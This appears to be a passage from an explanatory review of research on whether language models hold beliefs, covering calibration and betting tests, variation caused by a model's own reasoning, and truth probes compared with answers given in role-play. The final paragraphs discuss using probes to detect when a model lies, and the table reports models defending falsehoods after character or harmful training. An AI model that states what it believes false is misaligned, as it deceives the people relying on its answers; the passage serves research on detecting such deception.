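For the most capable models, predictions from z ordered 80 to 95 per cent of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Weaker models were much less predictable and were also sensitive to wording. Acting when the probability is above one third, treating a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and accepting a bet that wins two points or loses one should all lead to the same decisions. Weaker models often required higher confidence before betting, but this difference had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested.

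Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how capable models behave, but say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. They also measure degrees of belief, and turning these into yes-or-no beliefs with a threshold raises the lottery problem again.

They also had two models write several lines of reasoning about the same case, then asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which line of reasoning the model had written. Two copies of the same weights can therefore believe different things, which supports counting the text they have written as part of the agent's local state.

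A third approach uses a *truth probe*, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to separate true statements from false ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) compares probe readings with the answers models give while playing historical figures such as Darwin. These figures would have accepted some things now known to be false, for example that light travels through an ether. The probe's scale runs from 0, the average for false statements, to 1, the average for true ones. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B.

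| Training | Shift of falsehoods towards "true" | How often the model defended a falsehood when challenged |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% |
| Training that makes a model broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% |

After the lightest training, the model answered in character 98 per cent of the time when asked who it was, but the probe's reading hardly changed. The deeper character training made the model defend falsehoods about as often as the harmful training did, but shifted the probe's reading less than half as much. This comparison is rough because the model given harmful training was tested on a different set of falsehoods. Still, a model's answers and a probe's readings clearly can indicate different beliefs.

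The disagreement matters most for detecting deception. A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, so detecting one requires a measure of belief that can differ from what the model says. A probe's reading can differ from the model's answer, but Sturgeon and colleagues warn that probes may be tracking something other than belief, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Such a difference is therefore not enough to show that the model is lying.
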